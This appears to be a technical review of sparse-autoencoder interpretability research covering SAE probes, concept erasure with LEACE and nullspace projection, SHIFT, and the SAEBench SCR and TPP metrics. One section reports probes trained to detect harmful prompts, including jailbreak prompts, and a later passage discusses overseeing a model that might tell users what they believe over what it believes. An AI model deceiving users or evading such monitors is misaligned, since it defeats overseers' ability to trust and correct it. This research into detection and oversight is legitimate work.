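Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether a probe improves when it reads SAE latents instead of raw activations. If a few latents capture the concept, a probe restricted to them should have less opportunity to fit noise or spurious cues. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the last token. Their SAE probe works as follows:

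1. Convert the activations into latents with a public SAE.
2. For each latent, take the difference between its mean on the positive training examples and its mean on the negative ones.
3. Keep the k latents with the largest differences (16 or 128 in most tests).
4. Fit a logistic regression to these latents.

The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

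With several SAEs and several values of k, one of the SAE probes could easily score best by chance. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore picked the method with the best validation AUC on each dataset and recorded its test AUC, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. This requires validation data that resembles the test data, so for wrong labels and changed test texts they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression.

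| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | up to 1,024 balanced training examples | slightly worse with SAE probes available |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | no meaningful gain |
| Label noise | up to half of the labels corrupted | no gain over logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | altered test texts for 8 datasets | logistic regression better |

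SAE probes did best on validation data for 14 datasets under standard conditions and for up to 40 under the harder ones, but choosing them for those datasets didn't raise the average test score.

An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes when using each latent's maximum over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share of wins for SAE probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The share fell to 8.7 percent when they also gave the baseline access to all tokens, using a probe that learns which tokens to weight. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe this as a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once they had found a strong baseline.

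The covariate-shift result matters most for spurious cues. One task tested whether recognition of the phrase "living room" carried over to French translations. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the translations, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. This latent detects exactly what it is described as detecting, so it isn't spurious, but it works only in English.

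### Harmful prompts at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for a task closer to practical use. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma-2-9B to recognise prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful.

Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The 3,850 prompts used to test out-of-distribution performance came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that weren't in the 4,046 training prompts.

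A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 out of distribution. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set. About 20 latents together fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse out of distribution. The team had expected the latents to generalize better than the raw probe. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

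Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations on ordinary test prompts, and 0.048 lower out of distribution (0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE). The SAE's error term therefore contains information that matters mainly when the data changes. SHIFT keeps the error term, so it should largely avoid this loss, but CircuitLasso could be affected.

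The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could at best have matched it. Still, the gap disappointed the team, which decided to lower the priority of fundamental SAE research because of this result and negative results from other groups.

Marks objects that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than measuring the quality of SAEs. He never thought such an improvement especially likely. Even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly, a probe on a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thinks a fairer test is to have a person use their understanding of the latents to choose which to keep and which to block, as SHIFT does.

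Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version of that test, using the language model o1 as the judge. On three of the covariate-shift tasks, o1 ranked the eight most predictive latents by relevance, and the researchers dropped the least relevant first. Keeping only the top latent raised out-of-distribution AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the change of data, even though o1 had information about how the test texts would differ. Human-style judgement can therefore help an SAE probe somewhat, but this experiment gives no reason to expect the probe to overtake logistic regression.

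### Finding cues in a dataset

SAEs were more useful for inspecting data. One of the 113 tasks was to tell text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation and has an AUC of 0.82 on this task. The dataset had a spurious cue, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

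The researchers later found the same cue without an SAE by running their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that punctuation activated it most. But they already knew what to look for, so this doesn't show that they would have noticed the cue as quickly from the probe alone. They also point out that a probe gives one combined direction, while an SAE splits the evidence into parts that a person can read separately.

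Smith and colleagues similarly found that one of the SAE latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before training their probes. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, though the team thinks other methods would probably have found the cues too.

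The strongest result for a latent in these experiments concerns wrong labels. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 percent of the labels in a sample. On the disputed sentences, a single latent that responds to ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

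### Erasing a concept with linear probes

To remove a concept, one could train a linear probe to predict it and delete the direction the probe uses. If the probe has weights **w**, the projection

$$P_{N(\mathbf{w})} = I - \frac{\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^{\top}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}$$

removes that direction from any activation vector, so the probe gives every input the same score. But a new probe can often still find the concept.

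Suppose that the average activations for women and men differ by (2, 1), and that within each gender the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The best linear probe gives less weight to the noisier first entry, with weights proportional to (0.5, 1). Deleting this direction leaves the perpendicular direction, (2, −1), along which the two averages still differ by 1.3.

Iterative nullspace projection, introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), therefore repeats the procedure. It trains a probe, projects the data, trains another probe on what is left, and continues until no probe does better than chance. The final edit multiplies all the projections together:

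$$P = P_{N(\mathbf{w}_m)}\,P_{N(\mathbf{w}_{m-1})}\cdots P_{N(\mathbf{w}_0)}$$

Each round deletes a dimension, along with whatever else the network stored there. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would delete everything. Removing the difference between the averages, (2, 1), would have worked in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on gender in word embeddings. One projection of this kind hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

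*LEACE* (2023) explains why the averages are enough. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, on any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activations. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the labels. The smallest edit that achieves it, measured by the mean squared change, is

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}W(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

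Here **μ** is the mean of the activations, W rescales them to have equal variance in every direction, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and P projects onto the directions that covary with the concept z. For a yes-or-no concept, if the covariance matrix Σ of the activations is invertible, the formula simplifies to

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}}\,\mathbf{c}, \qquad \mathbf{c} = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x}, z), \quad \mathbf{a} = \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{c}.$$

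The vector **c** points along the difference between the two averages, and **a** holds the weights of a least-squares probe for the concept. The probe's score determines how much of **c** LEACE subtracts. This resembles ablating an SAE latent, except that the direction comes from labels.

LEACE also removes fewer dimensions than iterative nullspace projection. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection deleted 360. After those rounds, a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

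On the full *Bias in Bios* data, which covers many professions, LEACE erased gender from BERT's last layer. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The measure of bias was the gap between the share of women and the share of men in each profession whom the classifier identified correctly. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

Refitting the profession classifier to the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1 percent, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction in bias. This happened even though no linear probe could predict gender from the activations overall. In the SHIFT experiment, by contrast, retraining improved accuracy on the worst group.

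### What erasure leaves within each profession

The rebound is possible because LEACE equalises the averages of all women and all men, but not the averages of female nurses and male nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this difference in the context of privacy, where hospitals may want to share image activations for one diagnosis without revealing other facts about the patients. The argument applies equally to spurious cues.

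Suppose that being a nurse instead of a professor shifts the average activations by **p**, and being a woman instead of a man shifts them by **g**. Let β be the share of nurses among the women minus their share among the men. Then the difference between the average woman and the average man is

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{g} + \beta\,\mathbf{p}.$$

LEACE removes the whole of **δ**, including the part that comes from profession. If 90 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men are nurses, β is 0.8. Once **δ** is gone, adding **g** has the same effect as subtracting 0.8**p**. The four groups then have these average positions, measured in units of what remains of **p**:

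| | Nurse | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Man | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The average woman and the average man are now both at 0.1, which leaves no gender signal for a linear probe across the whole dataset. Within each profession, though, the two genders are 0.8 apart, in the opposite order. Female nurses and male professors, who made up most of the data, have moved close together.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If the average woman and the average man were the same within each profession, the overall difference between them would be β times the difference between the average nurse and the average professor. If that overall difference were zero and β were not, nurses and professors would have the same average too, and no linear probe could tell them apart. So whenever gender and profession are associated, global erasure either leaves gender readable within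 professions or destroys the linear signal for profession.

LEACE was tested on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four image networks. In all four, the erased attribute was still detectable among images with the same label for the other attribute. In a set of chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. After erasure, an attacker who saw only the activations did worse at guessing whether a patient had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. That comparison alone would suggest that nothing had leaked, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

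As a remedy, He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which removes the difference between the averages within each class. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost to LEACE, with about the same leakage within each diagnosis. However, fitting it requires task and attribute labels for every example, which amount to group labels, and the data must include all four groups. Someone repairing a classifier could use the same labels for DFR.

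In the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses, β is 1. The difference between the genders is then **g** + **p**, which is also the difference between the professions. A gender probe and a profession probe trained on these biographies have identical labels, so they are the same probe. LEACE makes the least-squares version of this probe give every biography the same score, including those of female professors and male nurses. Iterative nullspace projection does the same to its own probe in the first round. After LEACE, both classes have the same average, so retraining on them can't recover any linear signal. A concept eraser fitted only on these biographies therefore deletes the intended signal along with the cue.

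### Gender labels from other text

The gender labels needn't come from the ambiguous set. In biographies of people in other professions, or in general text about women and men, β could be close to zero, and the difference between the averages would be nearly **g** alone. One could test this against SHIFT as follows:

1. Run gender-labelled texts from elsewhere through Pythia-70M and average the activations at the layer the profession probe reads.
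2. Fit LEACE to these averages and their gender labels.
3. Apply the same edit to the ambiguous set and retrain the profession probe on it.
4. Measure worst-group accuracy on the balanced set.

Erasing gender with LEACE would be a natural alternative to SHIFT, but neither *Sparse Feature Circuits* nor *LEACE* reports this experiment. LEACE would also have been a tougher comparison than the neuron skyline, because with the same gender labels it can remove any direction, not only single neurons. Erasing gender would have kept most of the profession signal, because gender and profession are unrelated in the balanced set.

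Labels from other text might not work as well. LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it, and the average effect of gender in biographies of nurses and professors could be different. A classifier retrained on the ambiguous set would then use whatever gender signal remained. If the other texts associate women with care or medicine, β would be above zero and the edit would remove some of the signal for nursing. SAE features can also fail to transfer, as the "living room" latent shows.

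Marks thinks only about 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unforeseen problems. He expects most of the rest to come from overseeing a model's thinking without labelled data that isolates the unwanted concept, and he values SHIFT because it allows this. For gender, avoiding the need for such data saves very little effort, because a program can label thousands of passages by their pronouns.

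The saving would be larger for a concept that is hard to label in any text. Marks gives the example of a language model that might tell people either what it believes or what they believe. If the two always agree, you can't tell from its answers which it is doing. Another commenter doubts that this will come up often in practice, because anyone willing to do a lot of interpretability work could put that effort into creating data where the two differ.

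That seems right for many social cues and image backgrounds, but it is less clear for a model's motives, where even the person creating the data might not know the correct label. SHIFT would then need latents that a person can recognise as belonging to the unwanted motive. The DeepMind results make it less certain that such latents exist, since no single latent captured harmful intent even though a linear probe detected it easily. An unwanted motive might also be spread over many latents, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

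### Random-feature baselines

SHIFT also assumes that the latents a person reads correspond to something in the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as features do in real networks. The SAEs' number of latents and average number active matched those used to generate the data.

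All four types of SAE reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71 percent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the directions they found were the most common ones. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the others almost none. If real SAEs behave the same way, a frequent cue such as gender is a favourable case for SHIFT, and a rare cue could have no latent.

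Nobody knows the true directions in real networks, so Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts were fixed at random values or kept close to them. The "frozen decoder" version has random directions that never change, but its encoder still learns when to use them. In the "frozen encoder" version, the weights that help determine when latents become active stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder are learned. The "soft-frozen decoder" version can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

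These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing column gives accuracy. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The soft-frozen decoder also nearly matched the trained SAE (0.88 against 0.90) when a language model tested how well short descriptions predicted what activates each latent. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

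The conclusion seems sound for probing with one latent. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The evidence is weaker for editing because the soft-frozen decoder isn't very random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with nearly any target, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This leaves a lot of room for learning. With the directions completely frozen, the editing score dropped from 0.72 to 0.55. This comparison is probably the most relevant one for SHIFT, which relies on the latents' directions.

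At layer 19, however, the trained SAEs had an editing score of only about 0.51, and freezing the decoder lowered it by just 0.02. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. "Match" therefore overstates the baselines' overall performance, though the trained SAEs' lead was often small. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They didn't run SHIFT with their frozen SAEs, which would show directly how much of SHIFT's success depends on learned features.

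Another 2026 paper, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, compares SAEs trained from different random starting points. With limited training, their directions were hardly more alike than those of random dictionaries, even when the reconstruction error seemed to have settled. Latents chosen for ablation in one such SAE might therefore have no counterparts in another.

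Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering on AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had previously done poorly. Steering pushes a language model's output towards a chosen concept by adding that concept to the activations. However, a direction that works well for steering may not contain everything a classifier can use to detect the concept.

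## The spurious-correlation-removal score in SAEBench

The spurious correlation removal (SCR) score, an automated version of SHIFT, is a common way to evaluate SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 because most SAE builders compared their SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) now includes the score as one of its eight tests.

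SCR is meant for comparing SAEs with one another, so a high score doesn't show that ablating latents is a good way to repair a classifier. A 2026 audit found that even for comparing SAEs, SCR works badly.

### How SCR works

SHIFT needs a person to read latents for every SAE, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of them. SCR leaves the choice of latents to a probe. For professors and nurses, it works as follows:

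1. Train a linear probe to predict profession, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses.
2. Train another probe to predict gender.
3. Rank the SAE's latents by how much they contribute to the gender probe's answers.
4. Set the N highest-ranked latents to zero and leave the SAE's error term in place.
5. Measure the accuracy of the profession probe on a balanced set of biographies.

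The ranking in step 3 uses the absolute value of each latent's *attribution*:

$$I_j = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)\,\big(\bar f_j^{\,\text{women}} - \bar f_j^{\,\text{men}}\big)$$

Here **w** holds the gender probe's weights, **v**ⱼ is the latent's direction, and the bars mark its average activation on biographies of women and of men. Suppose **w**·**v**ⱼ is 0.5 for two latents. The first averages 3.0 on women and 0.4 on men, so its attribution is 1.3. The second averages 4.0 on women and 3.9 on men. It is more active than the first, but its attribution is only 0.05 because its activation hardly differs between women and men.

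SHIFT had to estimate each latent's effect from slopes. In SCR, the SAE and the probe work on the same layer and the probe is linear, so no estimate is necessary. The attributions add up exactly to the gap between the gender probe's average scores for women and men, apart from what passes through the error term **ε**:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\bar{\mathbf{x}}^{\,\text{women}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}^{\,\text{men}}\big) = \sum_j I_j + \mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\bar{\boldsymbol\varepsilon}^{\,\text{women}} - \bar{\boldsymbol\varepsilon}^{\,\text{men}}\big)$$

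The final score compares three accuracies on the balanced set:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on data without the spurious correlation. The score is 0 if the ablation left the biased probe's accuracy unchanged, 1 if it raised that accuracy to the oracle's, and negative if it lowered it.

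*SAEBench* uses eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, with gender as the cue. The other four are pairs of Amazon product categories, such as software and electronics, with the review's sentiment as the cue. The probes are trained on 4,000 texts and tested on another 1,000.

### A worked example

The 2024 paper lists accuracies on the balanced set for two models, in percent. The figures after ablation come from whichever SAE did best.

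| Model | Classes | Gender, before | Profession, before | Gender, after | Profession, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | 77 | 72 | 52 | 91 |
| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | 86 | 63 | 53 | 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | 64 | 86 | 83 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | 69 | 80 | 94 | 55 |

In the first row, profession accuracy rises from 72 to 91 percent. The paper doesn't list the oracle's accuracy, so take 93 percent purely as an illustration, which is what the oracle of Marks and colleagues reached on this model. The score is then

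$$\frac{91 - 72}{93 - 72} = \frac{19}{21} \approx 0.90.$$

The ablation closed nine tenths of the gap between the biased probe and the oracle, a score of 0.9. If the oracle's accuracy were 95 percent, the same ablation would score 0.83.

If the two figures after ablation come from the same SAE, average accuracy on female professors and male nurses rose from 45 to 89 percent. On the groups that match the training pattern, it fell from 99 to 93 percent. The score includes only the overall average, so it doesn't show whether accuracy is low for one group. For example, three groups at 100 percent and a fourth at 64 percent average 91 percent.

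### Limits as a measure of debiasing

Marks and colleagues value SHIFT because it doesn't need labelled data that isolates the cue. SCR lacks this advantage because step 2 trains the gender probe on gender labels. It also needs biographies in which gender and profession aren't perfectly correlated, because on the ambiguous set the two probes would be identical. Karvonen and colleagues compare their selection to the feature skyline in the SHIFT experiment.

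SAEBench also tests a version closer to SHIFT. This version ranks latents by their attribution to the biased probe, then uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how strongly each one relates to gender or profession. The model rates each latent from the five texts that activate it most and the five words it promotes most. The method ablates only latents rated as unrelated to the intended signal.

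The judge tended to miss real connections, so the researchers counted even its weakest positive rating as a connection. After they refined the prompt using 60 hand-labelled examples, its ratings agreed moderately with their own. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

Across SAEs, scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the quick, unfiltered version is probably good enough for comparing SAEs if the judged version is. But the quick version measures what ablation can achieve with labels for the cue, and LEACE could use the same labels.

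The table's Gemma-2-2B rows show another way the score differs from debiasing. The biased probe relied mainly on profession in this model, so removing gender could not improve it much. The researchers therefore ablated the profession latents and measured the gain in gender accuracy, which was 19 points for professors and nurses and 25 points for architects and journalists. This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but it would make no sense as a repair because it turns a fairly good profession classifier into a gender classifier.

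The reversal occurs because a probe's profession and gender accuracies on the balanced set can't add up to more than 150 percent. Half of the biographies are of female professors or male nurses, and on these the probe's answer can match either the profession or the gender, but not both. A probe with a profession accuracy of 95 percent therefore has a gender accuracy of at most 55 percent, which leaves almost no bias to remove.

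The score would also become very noisy. With a base accuracy of 90 percent and an oracle accuracy of 95, one point of accuracy changes the score by 0.2, and the sampling error on 1,000 test texts is about one point. For the 2024 version, Karvonen and colleagues looked for class pairs on which the biased probe was at least 60 percent accurate for both concepts, so SCR is measured on cases chosen because there was a bias to remove.

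Finally, the score does not compare ablation with group DRO or JTT. It compares ablation with two probes on the same activations, one of which, the oracle, resembles DFR and scores 1 by definition. An SCR of 0.35 means that ablation recovered about a third of the accuracy that a plain probe gains from balanced labels. Karvonen and colleagues say they were adapting concept-erasure tasks to measure progress in SAEs, not trying to improve on existing erasure methods.

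### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that can be made to coincide. Karvonen and colleagues devised a companion test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), so that they could also use ordinary classification datasets. TPP trains a separate yes-or-no probe for each of several classes, such as dentist, attorney and filmmaker. It then ablates the N latents that contribute most to one class's probe and measures how much worse each probe performs.

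Let D_ij be the drop in the accuracy of probe j after the ablation of the latents chosen for class i. The score is

$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j} D_{ij} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j} D_{ij}.$$

If ablating the dentist latents lowers the accuracy of the dentist probe by 30 points and that of the other probes by 3 points on average, dentists contribute 0.27 to the score. (*SAEBench* prints the formula with changes in accuracy instead of drops. Taken literally, this would give good SAEs negative scores, but the published scores are positive.)

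TPP is less closely related to debiasing than SCR is, because it rewards damage to a probe and does not measure whether any classifier improves. TPP is highest for SAEs with more than 400 latents active at a time, while SCR shows no such pattern.

*SAEBench* also tested SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights. These did much worse on SCR than SAEs trained on the real model, as one would hope, but oddly did better on TPP. The paper warns against reading much into this, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy and the scores aren't comparable across models.

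### SCR results by architecture

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order for each. The main results are for Gemma-2-2B SAEs with about 65,000 latents and N = 20, which is few enough latents for a person to inspect.

The usual ReLU design had the lowest SCR scores, and *Matryoshka* SAEs, which contain several nested dictionaries, had the highest. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, and so must each larger set that includes them, up to the whole dictionary. This tends to put broad concepts in the early latents and details in the later ones.

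The SCR scores appear only in plots, but the paper reports that the Matryoshka SAEs lead by 30 to 40 percent on SCR and one other test. This lead holds when roughly 40 to 200 latents are active at a time and often disappears above that range.

A larger ordinary dictionary tends to split a concept into narrower ones, so ten or twenty latents cover less of it. It may also show *feature absorption*. For example, a latent for women might not activate on the word "actress" if the latent for that word already includes the direction for women. Ablating the general latent would then leave some of the gender signal.

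These effects could explain why SCR fell for most architectures as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. They also matter in practice for SHIFT, because they determine how many latents a person has to find.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small model represents professions and demographic traits too weakly for the test to work. On Gemma-2-2B, the differences between architectures were similar for N between 5 and 50, but not at 500.

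The plots also include a baseline from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The researchers computed the components from 200 million activations and treated each one as a latent. This is a fair control for whether the SAE's sparse dictionary adds anything, because PCA doesn't use labels either. *SAEBench* gives no SCR figure for it in the text. It does report an accuracy of 0.65 for a baseline that reads single dimensions of the activations directly, but that figure comes from the test in which a probe sees only a few latents.

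Even a large lead over PCA would not show how SAEs compare with methods that use gender labels to find a direction. Scoring a single LEACE edit on the biased probe with the same formula would have provided that comparison. *SAEBench* acknowledges that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of its tasks and keeps those tasks for variety.

### Noise in the score

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the suite's tests and recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Chanin also co-authored *SAEBench* and worked on its test for feature absorption.

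The audit began by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Because the SAE doesn't change, any difference between runs is noise. These are the mean SCR scores and their standard deviations for two Gemma Scope SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| N | About 65,000 latents | About 16,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.174 ± 0.008 | 0.287 ± 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.263 ± 0.008 | 0.363 ± 0.011 |
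| 50 | 0.349 ± 0.016 | 0.410 ± 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.364 ± 0.016 | 0.347 ± 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.351 ± 0.022 | 0.302 ± 0.037 |

If two SAEs get one run each, their scores must differ by about 3.93 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable at the 95 percent level. This factor is 2.78, the t-distribution threshold when the standard deviation is estimated from five runs, multiplied by √2 because both scores are noisy. For the larger SAE, the smallest reliable difference is 0.031 at N = 10 and 0.086 at N = 500. By the same formula, averaging five runs per SAE would lower the N = 10 figure to about 0.012.

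This much noise hides small improvements but doesn't undermine the main *SAEBench* result. If Matryoshka SAEs lead by 30 percent and typical scores at N = 20 are around 0.3, the gap is about 0.09, roughly three times the smallest reliable difference at that N.

The choice of N matters more. At N = 10, the smaller dictionary scores 0.113 higher, far more than noise could explain. At N = 100 and N = 500, the larger one scores slightly higher, but the differences are within the noise. This pattern is consistent with a large dictionary spreading gender over more latents. The smaller SAE of this pair is the better choice for someone who can read only ten latents, while someone who can ablate hundreds has no clear reason to prefer either.

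TPP is much noisier at small N. On the larger SAE at N = 10, it averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The most reliable test in the audit was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes, using their 113 datasets. Its reliable difference was 0.008 for probes on five latents.

To see whether SCR can detect the small design changes that SAE builders usually compare, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. At N = 10, the choice of variant accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in SCR, and a different variant scored highest from each starting point.

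Getting three different winners is weak evidence by itself, since it would happen by chance 38 percent of the time. The low share of variation is stronger evidence, though most of the other tests did little better. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably separated the variants, and 4 of those 7 only measured reconstruction or how many latents were in use.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also followed two Matryoshka SAEs and two BatchTopK SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. At N = 10, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, while TPP rose for all four SAEs. At N = 50 and above, both scores fell for all four.

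The 2024 paper reported the opposite, that SCR improves during training on average. The two findings may well be compatible, since scores could rise steeply at the start and then slowly decline. In the 2024 experiments, the SAEs trained for 200 million tokens and gained 85 percent of their final score in the first 20 million. Chanin's figures leave out the first 100 million tokens.

Chanin treats the decline as a clear sign that something is wrong with the metric, because more training should make an SAE better. That seems right if SCR is supposed to measure general quality, but it measures only how much of one concept sits in a few latents, which could get worse while reconstruction improves. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in the post that first announced SAEBench, note that feature absorption increases with training time. If absorption is the cause, the falling score would be useful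 to someone who wants to ablate gender, even though it is misleading as a measure of the SAE's overall quality.

### A perfect SAE that doesn't win

Chanin also tested the scores on artificial activations, whose true features are known. These come from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* generator, which combines 16,384 feature directions. Some of the features belong to hierarchies where a child can be active only when its parent is.

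Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five architectures and seven levels of sparsity, with 4,096 latents each. Chanin also constructed a perfect SAE, whose latents were the first 4,096 true features (generally the most frequent) and had exactly the right activations.

The SCR test paired two features, one as the intended signal and the other as the cue. A probe was trained on examples with both features or neither to make it biased, and the score measured how well ablating latents for the cue corrected this bias. Each of three random seeds had 9 to 12 such pairs.

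Chanin compared the SCR ranking of the trained SAEs with two measures of their true quality. One pairs each latent's direction with a different true direction and averages the cosine similarities. The other checks whether latents are active on the same inputs as the true features. A rank correlation of 1 means that SCR ranks the SAEs correctly, and −1 means that it reverses the order.

| N | Correlation with match in direction | Correlation with match in activity |
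|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

At N = 10, SCR tracks the quality of the trained SAEs moderately well, but the perfect SAE scores lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At larger N, higher-quality SAEs tend to get lower scores.

A simplified case suggests one reason. Suppose a biased probe adds 2 when the intended feature is present and 2 when the cue is present, then subtracts 2, and answers yes if the total is positive. This classifies its training examples perfectly, with totals of 2 and −2. On balanced data, the totals depend on how much of the cue's contribution the ablation removes:

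| Cue removed | Both present | Intended feature only | Cue only | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 75% |
| Half | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 87.5% |
| All | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 75% |

The right answer is yes in the first two cases and no in the others, and a total of 0 counts as a random guess. Removing half of the cue improves accuracy, but removing all of it is no better than removing none. The offset of −2 was right only while the cue contributed to the total. With an offset of −1, removing all of the cue would give 100 percent accuracy.

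SHIFT can correct the offset by retraining the probe, as it probably did on Gemma-2-2B. In this example, setting the cue to its mean instead of zero would also correct it. SCR does neither, so it can penalise an SAE for isolating the cue too completely.

The problem may be milder for gender in biographies than for the cues in the artificial data, which are either present or absent. In the biographies, some latents respond to women and others to men, so ablating the two kinds moves the probe's score in opposite directions.

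The results at N = 500 are also hard to transfer because the dictionaries differ in size. Five hundred latents are 12 percent of the dictionary in the artificial test but less than 1 percent of the larger Gemma Scope SAE. Ablating 12 percent of the dictionary probably deletes much of the intended signal as well.

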